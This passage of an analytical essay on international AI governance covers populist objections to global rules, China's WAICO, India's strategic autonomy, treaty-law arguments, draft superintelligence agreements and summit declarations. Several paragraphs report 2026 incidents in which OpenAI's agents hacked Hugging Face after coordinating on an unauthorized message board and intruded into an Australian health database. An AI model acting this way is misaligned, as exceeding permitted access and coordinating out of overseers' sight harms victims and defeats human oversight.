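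The signatories compared advanced AI to nuclear systems and aviation, and said it could be used to design bioweapons and break into critical infrastructure. They wanted mandatory testing and government approval before release. They described an "America First" policy as one that protects Americans from the companies as well as from foreigners. Bannon has also backed a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to ban building new data centers, according to The Jerusalem Post.

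Bannon and Sanders, the left-wing independent from Vermont, shared a stage in Washington on September 15, 2026, at the Pro-Human Assembly, another event organized by the Future of Life Institute. Sanders said that a handful of the richest people in the world had made virtually all the decisions about AI. Bannon, who spoke next, praised Sanders's summary of the risk and said that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". He added that the chief executives want to "socialize all the risk" and keep the profits (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*).

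Sanders and Bannon differed on remedies. Sanders wants Congress to act. Earlier that month he had announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, the first such call by a prominent American politician, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Bannon would rather have Trump use executive power. He said legislation is "going to be enormously complicated and take a while". Relying on one elected leader to move quickly is consistent with populism, but it also makes the policy depend on a president who had dismissed existential fears as a hoax the day before.

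Sanders and Bannon differed more on international agreement. Sanders called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem" from the Chinese Communist Party first, and only then turn to rules at home. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, quotes him as specifying "No chips, no black marketed chips, no free ride off American technology". Javaid and Huo (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, judged the two men's proposals far apart. None of the measures Bannon demanded that day needs China's consent or gives an outside body any authority.

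A quarantine could still leave room for a treaty. During the Cold War the United States kept strategic technology from the Soviet Union while negotiating limits on missiles with it. Bannon's sequence also offers an answer to the usual complaint against restraint, which House Speaker Mike Johnson made that same Tuesday when he said "We cannot have a moratorium" because "We will lose the race." If China can't get the chips, the United States can be careful without losing the race. That holds only while the quarantine works, and Chinese developers already build capable models of their own.

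Bannon's signature on the 2025 statement is hard to reconcile with his approach to China. The signatories wanted superintelligence banned until scientists had found a safe way to build it and the public demanded it. An American ban would not stop a Chinese company, so an effective ban seems to require some agreement with Beijing. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, argued that such a ban would probably end with a consortium of governments building the technology themselves, Marketing AI Institute reports. He called that "the worst possible way to build superintelligence", because governments already have armies and police. That outcome isn't inevitable, since states could enforce a ban without starting a joint project, but the statement's populist signatories left open the question he raises.

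Conservative media reflect the same divisions. In January 2026, a White House correspondent for *The Daily Signal* told Bannon on *War Room* that four coalitions were competing for Trump's attention on AI. One, led by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, wanted faster development, and the other three had united against it, according to Perrotta (2026), in *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon*. *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion piece in the conservative *Washington Examiner*, asked for more than Bannon has by urging Trump to secure a strong international agreement with Xi. It presented the agreement as a test of Trump's skill at making deals, which lets a nationalist support a treaty without praising the UN.

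Argentina's Javier Milei, by contrast, objects to state control of AI as such, so he would presumably oppose a national licensing office as much as an international one. He and Bannon are both populists who admire Trump, but they would take opposite sides on a bill to regulate AI domestically.

### What voters and populist governments do

Republican voters seem closer to Bannon than to Trump on whether AI needs rules. Fortune reported in May 2026 that most Republicans, like most Americans, fear what AI will do to jobs, education and children's mental health, and that many religious Christians regard it as a kind of false god. In April and May 2025, Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. It asked them to choose between keeping government rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slows development, and developing AI as quickly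 as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty percent preferred the rules, including 79% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats.

These numbers make it hard to argue that an elite is imposing AI safety on an unwilling public. But Gallup asked about rules made by the American government. A Republican who chose those rules could still oppose letting a foreign inspector into a data center, and Bannon's position shows how easily the two views fit together. Pollsters would need to ask separately about support for an international body, and the answer might well depend on the wording. "A treaty with China" and "UN control of AI" describe overlapping policies but would attract very different people.

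Hostile speeches are also an uncertain guide to how governments treat the international bodies they already belong to. In *Hello, goodbye*, Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas (2019) studied 493 intergovernmental organizations since 1945 and found about 200 withdrawals. They tested whether nationalism at home, features of the organizations, or geopolitical conditions explained the exits. States were more likely to leave when their preferences had drifted from those of other members or when other countries had already left, and nationalism was not the main driver.

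Nationalism and populism overlap but are not the same, and most of these withdrawals happened before the recent wave of populist leaders. With AI, governments are also mostly deciding whether to create an organization, not whether to leave one. A populist government that quits an established institution gives up benefits its citizens may notice, but it loses nothing visible by rejecting a new AI agency. Anti-globalist rhetoric may therefore have more influence on AI governance than it had on the withdrawals in the study.

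## Sovereignty arguments from China, India and smaller states

Trump and Bannon cite sovereignty as a reason to keep the UN away from AI, while Chinese officials cite it to argue that the UN should set common rules. Many governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America also tend to favor a UN role, partly because they have little control over AI and so would give up little by accepting one.

### Equal sovereignty

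In July 2026, Chinese diplomats submitted a position paper to the first full meeting of a new UN forum on information technology security in New York. China had for years promoted "cyber sovereignty", the idea that each government should control its own part of the internet. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026) presents "digital sovereignty" as the next principle after cyber sovereignty.

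The argument begins with the UN Charter, under which Togo has the same legal standing as the United States. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs therefore holds, in *China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), that each state may choose its own path for developing AI and decide which foreign AI products to use, and that nobody may force it to take sides. The argument also holds that rules that cross borders should come from a forum open to every state. China's State Council Information Office (2026) said in a June white paper that the UN was founded for this purpose, as a platform where countries handle international affairs through dialogue. The ministry rejects both rules that one country imposes on others and "small-circle governance", a phrase that would cover the G7. It also insists that companies should not take over states' governing role.

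Part of the paper criticizes American export controls without naming them. The ministry objects to technological monopoly and to the deliberate cutting of supply chains, which it wants kept open. That demand does not follow from equal sovereignty, because a government's right to choose which chips to buy does not normally oblige another government to sell them, and deciding what may leave the country is itself an exercise of sovereignty. China used that power in 2025 when it restricted exports of rare-earth metals. States are also not equal in every part of the UN, since China is one of five with a veto in the Security Council.

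### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also founded its own organization, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025 and warned of an emerging AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement, including ten African and twelve Asian countries as well as Russia, Serbia, Brazil and Cuba, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more, among them Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6, Xinhua's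 *Roundup* (2026) reported. By then WAICO had 38 founding members, and China was the first to ratify, according to 曹 and 孙 (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*.

WAICO plans mostly to offer practical help. Its first priority is building AI skills and capacity in developing countries through training, joint research and policy exchanges. It will also match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and support the UN's work on AI, according to 孙 and 周 (2026) in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), the RCC, a grouping of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, also lists harmonizing technical standards among WAICO's tasks.

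None of these functions would let WAICO inspect a laboratory, license a model or punish a member. Chinese officials promise that it will not put "unnecessary" constraints on members' AI development or affect their cooperation with outsiders. It belongs near common standards on the ladder of obligations. IANS reported that in June 2026 US Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau still called for dispelling "the myth of AI global governance" developing in the UN and WAICO. If by governance he meant central control, his description does not fit the organization Beijing has built.

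WAICO is more likely to give China influence than control. If 38 countries align their technical standards in Shanghai, Chinese systems may become the easiest for them to buy. Xi Jinping also promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Divided evenly among the other 37 founding members, that would be about 27 places a year each, negligible for Indonesia but considerable for Dominica, an island state of roughly 70,000 people.

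WAICO operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), although the Chinese government calls the UN the proper forum. Chinese officials answer that the organization follows the UN Charter and will help carry out the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had proposed in 2023. But with 38 member states, and China as both initiator and host, WAICO is closer to a small circle than the 193-member General Assembly is. Its smaller members will have a real say only if the voting rules and the secretariat's funding keep China from dominating it.

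### What a vote is worth

"Every nation needs a seat at the table," Guterres told the Shanghai conference, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Without one, a country such as Togo must live with decisions that others make. Officials in Washington decide which chips it can import, and foreign companies decide what their models will do and in which languages. Togo can refuse a product but has no part in designing the product's rules. A seat would give it one vote among 193, which is a small say but more than it has now.

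The United States, by contrast, can already regulate the leading American developers as it likes, so submitting those decisions to a universal body would reduce its control. The least populous two-thirds of UN members hold less than a tenth of the world's people, and very few of them host a frontier developer. A majority could therefore vote for limits that would burden almost only other countries. American officials who see universal voting as a loss of sovereignty for their country are right, and officials in Togo can also be right that it would strengthen their country's sovereignty.

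How much small and large states gain or lose depends on the body's powers. General Assembly resolutions on AI are recommendations, so they give small states a hearing without binding large ones. A binding vote would matter more to both, but a rule on frontier AI would achieve little if the United States stayed out, and Washington could demand a veto as a condition of joining. Small states can also sell their votes, or find it hard to oppose a country that trains their officials and finances their data centers. An Asian diplomat quoted by TNW, citing Reuters, said only that China "portrays itself" as speaking for countries left behind.

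China is also a strong state. It is enthusiastic about equal votes because it can expect support from many developing countries, with which it shares a grievance over American export controls. China has not yet shown that it would accept a binding decision against a Chinese developer.

### India's autonomy and access

India's governments have long called their foreign policy "strategic autonomy", meaning that they work with rival powers without joining either camp. For AI, this means India can use foreign chips and models so long as no single supplier can dictate to it. According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), Indian policy aims to use the country's large digital public infrastructure to deliver services in 22 languages, without building a wholly independent set of chips, data centers and models.

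Access matters to India as much as independence. The first AI summit, at Bletchley Park, was a closed event about risks, but India opened the New Delhi summit to 300,000 people. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's technology ministry, called this a deliberate effort to democratize the summit. Many governments there feared that economic or regulatory barriers would shut them out of AI, or that they would get systems unsuited to their needs.

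This fear gives India a reason to be wary of binding safety rules, as well as of American or Chinese dominance. India has never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory because it lets five states keep their weapons and denies them to everyone else. A cap on AI training could draw the same objection if governments set it at a level American and Chinese companies had already passed. The declaration India sponsored in New Delhi refers to voluntary and non-binding frameworks, which avoid this objection.

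Kratsios adapted his sales pitch to this audience by calling strategic autonomy "a necessity for independent nations" and offering American technology as the way to get it. Under the American AI Exports Program, partner countries would build their own systems on American chips, cloud services and models, and sensitive data would stay inside their borders. Keeping data at home addresses the worry about foreign access to it, but not India's older worry about depending too much on one supplier.

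### Owning AI or sharing it

Governments that fear dependence on foreign AI disagree about what to do about it. Some want computing capacity, data and models at home, so that they can apply their own law to the data and have models trained in languages that foreign companies neglect. At least in principle, this would also prevent a foreign official from cutting off their access.

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, thinks this would leave countries a generation behind. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* (2026), he blames the UN for encouraging it. He writes that the Secretary-General, in his reports, seeks an "irreducible minimum" of AI for every country, and that the secretariat has proposed a multibillion-dollar fund to help pay for it. He imagines forty governments each subsidizing a national champion to do the same thing, in markets too small to support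 even one. By the time they have rebuilt last year's technology, he argues, the frontier will have moved. Thiel reasons similarly in his 2014 business book *Zero to One*, arguing that companies that copy others compete away their profits, while a company that invents something new has the market to itself.

Helberg's alternative is "innovation sovereignty", which he defines as "the power not to copy what exists, but to create what does not." Countries would specialize and trade with trusted partners through Pax Silica, the American-led technology coalition he designed. One country might supply computing power and another minerals or capital. He cites 5G mobile networks as a precedent. No American company made the core radio equipment, so American firms bought it from allies and concentrated on cloud services and software.

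He is right about scale. According to the report summarized in the Brookings article, written with the Centre for European Policy Studies, most countries cannot feasibly control the whole AI supply chain. A national data center usually still runs on imported chips, so its owner has replaced one foreign dependence with another.

Helberg's argument from profit is much weaker. Governments keep grain reserves without expecting to make money on them, and a reserve of computing power could serve a similar purpose. Competition that drives margins toward zero also lowers prices, which helps countries that mainly buy AI. He predicts that American firms will keep "the fat margins", but their foreign customers would be paying for those margins.

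The 5G comparison also overlooks the fact that a radio mast usually keeps working for some time after relations with its manufacturer sour, while a company can withdraw an AI model hosted abroad the same day. And the United States cared a great deal about who supplied the masts, keeping the Chinese manufacturer Huawei out of its own networks and pressing its allies to do the same.

### When the supplier cuts access

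Helberg published his essay during the June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's two most advanced models. The American order targeted non-US residents, but Anthropic suspended the models for everyone. European lawmakers then renewed their calls for digital independence from the United States. *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, cites Reuters for these events. Helberg's essay does not mention the shutdown. The shutdown is a serious problem for his plan, which depends on trust between partners, because the order affected customers in friendly countries too.

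The shutdown was temporary, and the order did not cover Anthropic's older models, so the case does not prove that every country needs a complete AI industry. For a ministry that relied on either model, a second supplier or an open-weight model running on its own machines would have helped, but owning a data center would not. Chinese developers give away open-weight models, and nobody can take back a copy that a country has already downloaded. But the developers could stop releasing new ones, and authorities in Beijing have discussed limiting foreign access to the best models.

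The Brookings article calls the middle course "managed interdependence". A government identifies where it depends on others, finds more than one supplier, and insists on compatible systems so that it can switch between them. This costs more than relying on one trusted partner but far less than Helberg's forty national champions. The "irreducible minimum" he objects to may not be so different from managed interdependence, since it falls short of a complete domestic industry.

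Partnership would also be safer if the supplier's government promised to give notice before cutting off access, or to exempt hospitals and public services. But the promise would do little for the buyer unless it limited how the United States used its export controls in an emergency. Washington would then be accepting an international obligation about AI to protect other countries' sovereignty. China's position paper calls for open supply chains, which would put a similar limit on Beijing if the proposal ever became a treaty.

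### Inspection and human rights

China's support for international rules also has limits. The position paper endorses global standards and a global system for testing large AI models' risks, but does not specify who would run the tests. Chinese laboratories could apply a common standard without violating the ministry's principles of non-interference and government leadership. Letting foreign officials into a Chinese developer's data center would be much harder to reconcile with those principles. But a government's tests of its own companies give its rivals little assurance, which is a serious weakness if the rivals are limiting their own training in return.

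Governments have also kept military AI out of the UN's new process. A July 2025 draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) already limited both the scientific panel and the annual dialogue to non-military uses. This exclusion suits any government with a military AI program, whether or not it supports global governance.

Governments divide differently over human rights. The Council of Europe based its AI treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. China's position paper does not mention human rights, and it uses "democratic" only to describe how states should run the internet together. The principles Chinese officials list for WAICO are sovereign equality, mutual respect and consultation, none of which sets conditions on how a member treats its own citizens. Kratsios defended national control of AI by arguing that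 elected representatives should make the law, whereas China's argument for equal sovereignty applies equally to unelected governments.

Inspection and human-rights conditions would also affect different states. Inspectors looking for very large training runs would spend most of their time in the United States and China, and would find almost nothing to examine in Laos or Tanzania. A human-rights clause would apply to every government that uses AI for policing or surveillance. Some small states might therefore welcome inspectors in American and Chinese data centers but reject any clause about their own police.

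## The case that binding agreements are an exercise of sovereignty

Supporters of international AI rules answer the charge that treaties take sovereignty away with an old argument: a state that could not make binding promises would be less sovereign than one that could. They also argue, on practical grounds, that a country refusing common rules keeps its legal independence but still has to live with AI that companies build elsewhere.

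### The Wimbledon judgment

The usual authority for the legal argument is the Permanent Court of International Justice's *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923). In March 1921 the Wimbledon, a British steamship chartered by a French company, tried to carry munitions for Poland through Germany's Kiel Canal. Poland had been at war with Soviet Russia, and German officials cited Germany's neutrality in turning the ship away. But in the Treaty of Versailles, Germany had promised to keep the canal open to ships of every nation at peace with it. Britain, France, Italy and Japan sued, and the court ruled for them by nine votes to three.

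The judges accepted that the treaty restricted how Germany could use its sovereign rights, but denied that Germany had given up its sovereignty by agreeing to it, because the right to enter such engagements is itself "an attribute of State sovereignty". A report in the United Nations' *Law of Treaties* (1952) discusses this ruling alongside the case of protected states. Another government ran these states' foreign relations, and they usually could not make their own treaties. By the same reasoning, a US president who agreed with China to cap training runs would be using a power that dependent territories lack.

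The holding refutes the claim that every binding agreement violates sovereignty, but few careful opponents claim this. The right to sign treaties also includes the right to decline them. Kratsios objects mainly to delegation, and the judgment does little to answer his objection because the canal rule was already in the treaty Germany signed.

Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles under an Allied threat to resume the war, which Krasner would call coercion. Under today's treaty law, an agreement is void if a state signs it under an unlawful threat of force, but usually not if the state signs under economic pressure. An AI agreement would therefore usually bind a country that joined only to keep its supply of chips.

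The German judge, Walther Schücking (1923), dissented over how to read the treaty. He thought the right of passage might be an exceptional right over foreign territory, and that courts should interpret such rights to limit the host state's sovereignty as little as possible. Foreign inspectors' access to a data center would be a similar right. Negotiators could write his rule into an AI agreement by giving inspectors only the powers that the text lists.

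### Harm from other countries' AI

The practical argument rests on spillovers, the effects of one country's AI on people in another. Both of the 2026 incidents involving OpenAI's agents are examples. The agents that hacked Hugging Face in July had coordinated through an unauthorized message board, according to the Center on International Cooperation's summary of the UN scientific panel's account. This is the weaker example because Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, so American law could in principle have dealt with both the agents' developer and their victim.

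The Australian incident is a much clearer case, because an American company's agent got into a health statistics database over which Australia's government had full legal authority. Australian officials could prosecute, seek compensation or ban OpenAI's products, but none of these would give them a say in how OpenAI contains its agents before an incident. An agreement with the United States on containment and incident reporting might give them that say. In return, Australia would accept the same duties for its own developers, which would be a small burden because it has no leading frontier company.

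Larger countries face the problem too. The Decoder reports in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. They argued that no single company or country can slow it down alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

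The spillover argument explains the problem well but is a weaker reason to sign a particular agreement. A treaty on containment would have done nothing for Australia if the United States had stayed out. The United States also has less to gain than Australia, since it can already regulate OpenAI by itself. And a bad common rule would impose the same mistake on every member, while separate national rules let governments learn from one another. An agreement gives a state real control only if the countries that produce the harm join and the rule reduces that harm.

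### The September 2026 appeals

On September 21, 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published an appeal with leaders from 18 other countries and the president of the European Commission. Eleven of the 20 countries listed in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) are European, including Germany and Spain. The others include Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reports that the number of countries had reached 26 by September 25, still without the United States or China.

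The signatories wanted companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

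The leaders' request was cautious. Every government would have stayed free to decide whether the institution should exist, and the leaders did not ask for a body that could license models or halt a training run. They called testing "mandatory" without saying who would enforce it.

Some AI companies wanted a body with a larger role. Hallas (2026) noted in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* that the leaders' call echoed Anthropic's proposal for a global body. Anthropic had also said that slowing AI development worldwide would probably be good if it were possible, citing evidence that its models could help train their successors. A week later, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog*, OpenAI proposed an international organization that would make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when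 needed". Such an organization could coordinate a slowdown without having the power to order one, but its role would go well beyond convening a meeting.

France brought the question to the Security Council on September 23. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age. France argued that the Council should address AI because it makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. The speakers included Bengio, as co-chair of the UN scientific panel, and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face. Sam Altman, whose company's agents had hacked Hugging Face two months earlier, warned, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Dario Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons.

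British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband made the sovereignty argument most directly, saying the executives were telling governments that preventing disaster "cannot be left to them", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He promised to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek a single set of global standards. Kratsios opposed new global structures at the same meeting. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, restated his government's case for equal sovereignty and urged countries to promote open-source models.

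In October, around 400 researchers went further and called for an international body to enforce safety standards (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). Governments were more cautious. On November 9, nine of them, including five of the first to support the September call, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) with nine companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories agreed that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone, which is the spillover argument in brief. They also recognized a need to clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including harm that crosses borders.

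But the signatories created no international body. Companies are to follow standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognize, and governments will explore whether a mechanism for sharing incident reports would help. The governments that signed in Paris are much closer to Kratsios on who enforces the rules than the speeches in New York suggest.

### Rules written after a state signs

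Consent is harder to defend when a state can't read every obligation before it signs, as is often the case. UN members agree in the Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and in 2004 the Council used this power to order every state to pass laws keeping weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. If France is right that frontier AI falls within the Council's remit, the Council could issue similar orders about AI, although the United States or China could veto them.

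Two versions of a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute show why the procedure for later changes matters. In the earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website, a 15-member council would decide most matters by simple majority, so the United States could be outvoted. In an urgent case, the head of the new agency could change the limit on training immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Every party would have to accept any amendment to the main text.

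In the later version, Scher and colleagues give these powers to a council that starts with only the United States and China. Each can veto technical changes, and the two together can amend the agreement for everyone. Other members can recommend amendments, but the council may ignore them. Scher and colleagues say this arrangement reflects where power over AI lies and allows faster changes. The later version protects American sovereignty much better than the earlier one did, but it protects Kenya's sovereignty much less.

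Kenya would know the procedure when it signed, so a defender can compare its consent to that of citizens who accept laws that a future parliament will pass. The comparison is imperfect because citizens can vote a parliament out, while Kenya could not remove the United States or China from the council. An agreement would protect Kenya's consent better if each member could reject a new rule within a fixed period, although members could then reject urgent safety rules too.

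### The cost of leaving

If members cannot block new rules, their consent depends heavily on being able to leave. The jurist Hans Wehberg (1959), in *Pacta Sunt Servanda*, reported the majority view that a fundamental change of circumstances lets a state demand revision of a treaty in good faith, but not end it unilaterally. A government that wants a reliable right to leave therefore has to negotiate one before signing.

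The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues lets a country withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The Chemical Weapons Convention has similar wording but requires only 90 days' notice. During the 12 months, however, the departing country would have to hand over or disable its chip-making equipment and every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would lose data centers that run existing models as well as those that train new ones.

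The authors acknowledge that these terms go beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in past treaties. They defend the terms by pointing to North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons, and by arguing that one country's departure could start a race. Those are serious reasons for making exit difficult, but the difficulty weakens any claim that members remain bound by choice. This is especially true because the authors expect the restrictions might have to last for decades, which would leave many voters living under an agreement signed before they could vote.

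### States that never joined

The consent argument is hardest to apply to countries that have not joined the agreement. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, only members may own or operate AI chips whose unsupervised use could lead to superintelligence. The earlier version also restricts sales of ordinary advanced chips to non-members, and defines those chips broadly enough to include the processors in recent phones.

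Denying chips to countries outside an agreement is compatible with sovereignty in the legal sense, for the same reason that export controls are. But if every chip-producing country joined the agreement, an outsider would have nobody to buy from and could stay out only by giving up most of its prospects in AI.

Force is much harder to justify. The draft lets members sabotage AI projects through cyberattacks, seize chips or strike data centers, in both member and non-member states. Force would have to be proportionate and a last resort, and other members would agree not to regard it as aggression. But a treaty cannot waive the rights of a state that has not joined it. The UN Charter, which prevails over other treaties, generally bans force except in self-defense or with the Security Council's authorization. The proposal appeals to self-defense, but the Charter's article on that right refers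 to an armed attack. A training run is not an armed attack, and even lawyers who accept striking first usually require that an attack be imminent.

The threshold is also low. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and presumes that anyone who exceeds the limit without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times that many. A non-member could therefore expose itself to attack by training a model with a third of the computation used for R1.

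Scher and colleagues reply that a halt has to cover every country, because superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. They think it would be intolerable for even one country to build superintelligence outside an agreement, the way India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They expect few countries to hold out, because members would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

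They also argue that states already use force against dangerous programs, regardless of treaties, and cite the American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Writing the threat into the agreement would strengthen deterrence and make it possible to limit abuse. An attacker would have to publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and could not annex territory or impose regime change. The council would review each attack afterwards. These limits are better than none, but the council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against its own strike.

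The draft lists asking the Security Council to act among the steps before force, and doing so would give members a firmer legal basis. Nearly every state has accepted the Council's authority by joining the UN, and the Council sanctioned North Korea in 2006, after the country had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the permanent members could still veto any measure against themselves or their allies.

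The reply takes the spillover argument to the point where it conflicts with the argument from consent. An agreement that binds only its signatories leaves a holdout free to build what it likes, but if the danger justifies stopping the holdout, its consent no longer matters. For harms like the intrusion into Australia's database, governments can respect consent and rely on reporting duties and compensation. If one training run could end in human extinction, few governments would let a holdout finish it. Those that intervened would be acting in self-preservation, and the Wimbledon judgment would not support them.

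## What the objections changed at AI summits and the United Nations

Governments have not yet agreed to anything like a treaty backed by force. Their main worldwide texts on AI are the non-binding declarations of the four AI summits and a few UN resolutions. If sovereignty objections changed these texts, the effect should appear in the wording, the signatories or the votes. There are some signs of an effect in all three, but they are weaker than the American speeches would suggest.

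### Four summits, four texts

The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned at Bletchley Park in November 2023 that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed that many AI risks cross borders and that governments can best address them together (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

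Six months later, in Seoul, governments described the dangers in more detail. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, reproduces a declaration by the leaders of ten countries and the EU and a longer statement by ministers from 27 countries and the EU, neither of which China joined. The ministers said a model could be severely dangerous if it could help terrorists or other non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or if it could escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

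The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, which around 60 governments and organizations endorsed in Paris in February 2025, does not include those proposals. It deals mostly with access for poorer countries, jobs and energy use. The signatories praised the two earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety but did not mention catastrophic harm. The text that governments adopted in New Delhi a year later, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), does not contain the words "safety" or "risk".

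| | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 and the EU; China in neither | About 60 countries and organizations, including China but not the US or UK | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency, including the US, UK and China |
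| Catastrophic risk | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "severe risks" (ministers) | No mention | No mention; "potential security aspects" |
| Commitments | Study the risks together; develop national policies based on risk | Share testing methods; identify thresholds for severe risk | Widen access; study effects on work and energy use | Cooperate on access, skills and security through voluntary measures |
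| Sovereignty | No mention, but approaches may differ with "national circumstances" | No mention, but governments set frameworks in their "respective jurisdictions" | No mention | "while respecting national sovereignty" |
| Follow-up | A research network and further summits | A network of AI safety institutes | A platform for public-interest AI; the planned UN panel and dialogue | Voluntary platforms, including one for sharing security tools |

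The New Delhi text is the only one of the four to mention sovereignty. It also places much more emphasis on compliance being voluntary. The word "voluntary" appears in it ten times and never in the Bletchley and Seoul texts, although those were no more enforceable.

National control was nevertheless part of the arrangement from the start. The Bletchley signatories let each country classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws. In Seoul, ministers took responsibility for frontier models in their own jurisdictions and did not propose giving it to anyone else. Neither text transferred authority from governments to an international body.

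### The refusals in Paris

The United States and the United Kingdom had quite different complaints when they declined to sign in Paris, though newspapers often reported the two refusals together.

The American delegation gave no detailed public explanation for not signing. Vance's speech to the summit is the best guide, and Kratsios later described the speech's purpose as moving the conversation "from safety to opportunity". But the Paris statement had already moved a long way in that direction and imposed none of the heavy regulation Vance attacked. The delegation probably objected more to the passages that called for sustainable AI, mentioned gender equality, and hoped to avoid concentration in the AI market. The Trump administration had spent its first three weeks reversing federal policies on climate and diversity, so it was unlikely to sign a statement with "inclusive and sustainable"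 in its title.

Washington also had a sovereignty-related reason not to sign the statement. Its signatories reaffirmed a commitment to start a UN dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel. The Biden administration had accepted the same commitment less than five months earlier, when the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact. It is impossible to say how much this passage influenced Vance's delegation compared with the others.

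Explaining Britain's decision, a government spokesperson said that ministers agreed with much of the declaration but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Britain signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit, and Downing Street denied that it was following the United States. Days later the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which is consistent with its complaint about national security.

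Britain's stated objection was nearly the opposite of the American one. The United States disliked global governance, while Britain wanted the signatories to be clearer about how it would work. Britain is therefore a poor example of resistance to international authority, though people often cite it as one.

There is some reason not to fully accept Britain's explanation for refusing to sign the Paris statement. A year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is vaguer about security and does not discuss global governance at all. By the standard it applied in Paris, it should have declined again. Britain made the same choice as the United States both times, so a wish to stay close to Washington would explain both decisions. But two summits are weak evidence for that, and ministers may have decided that a second refusal would offend India for no gain.

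The summit adopted its statement despite both refusals, but the statement carried much less weight without the signatures of the United States, which leads in AI, and the United Kingdom, which had started the summits.

### Why Washington signed in New Delhi

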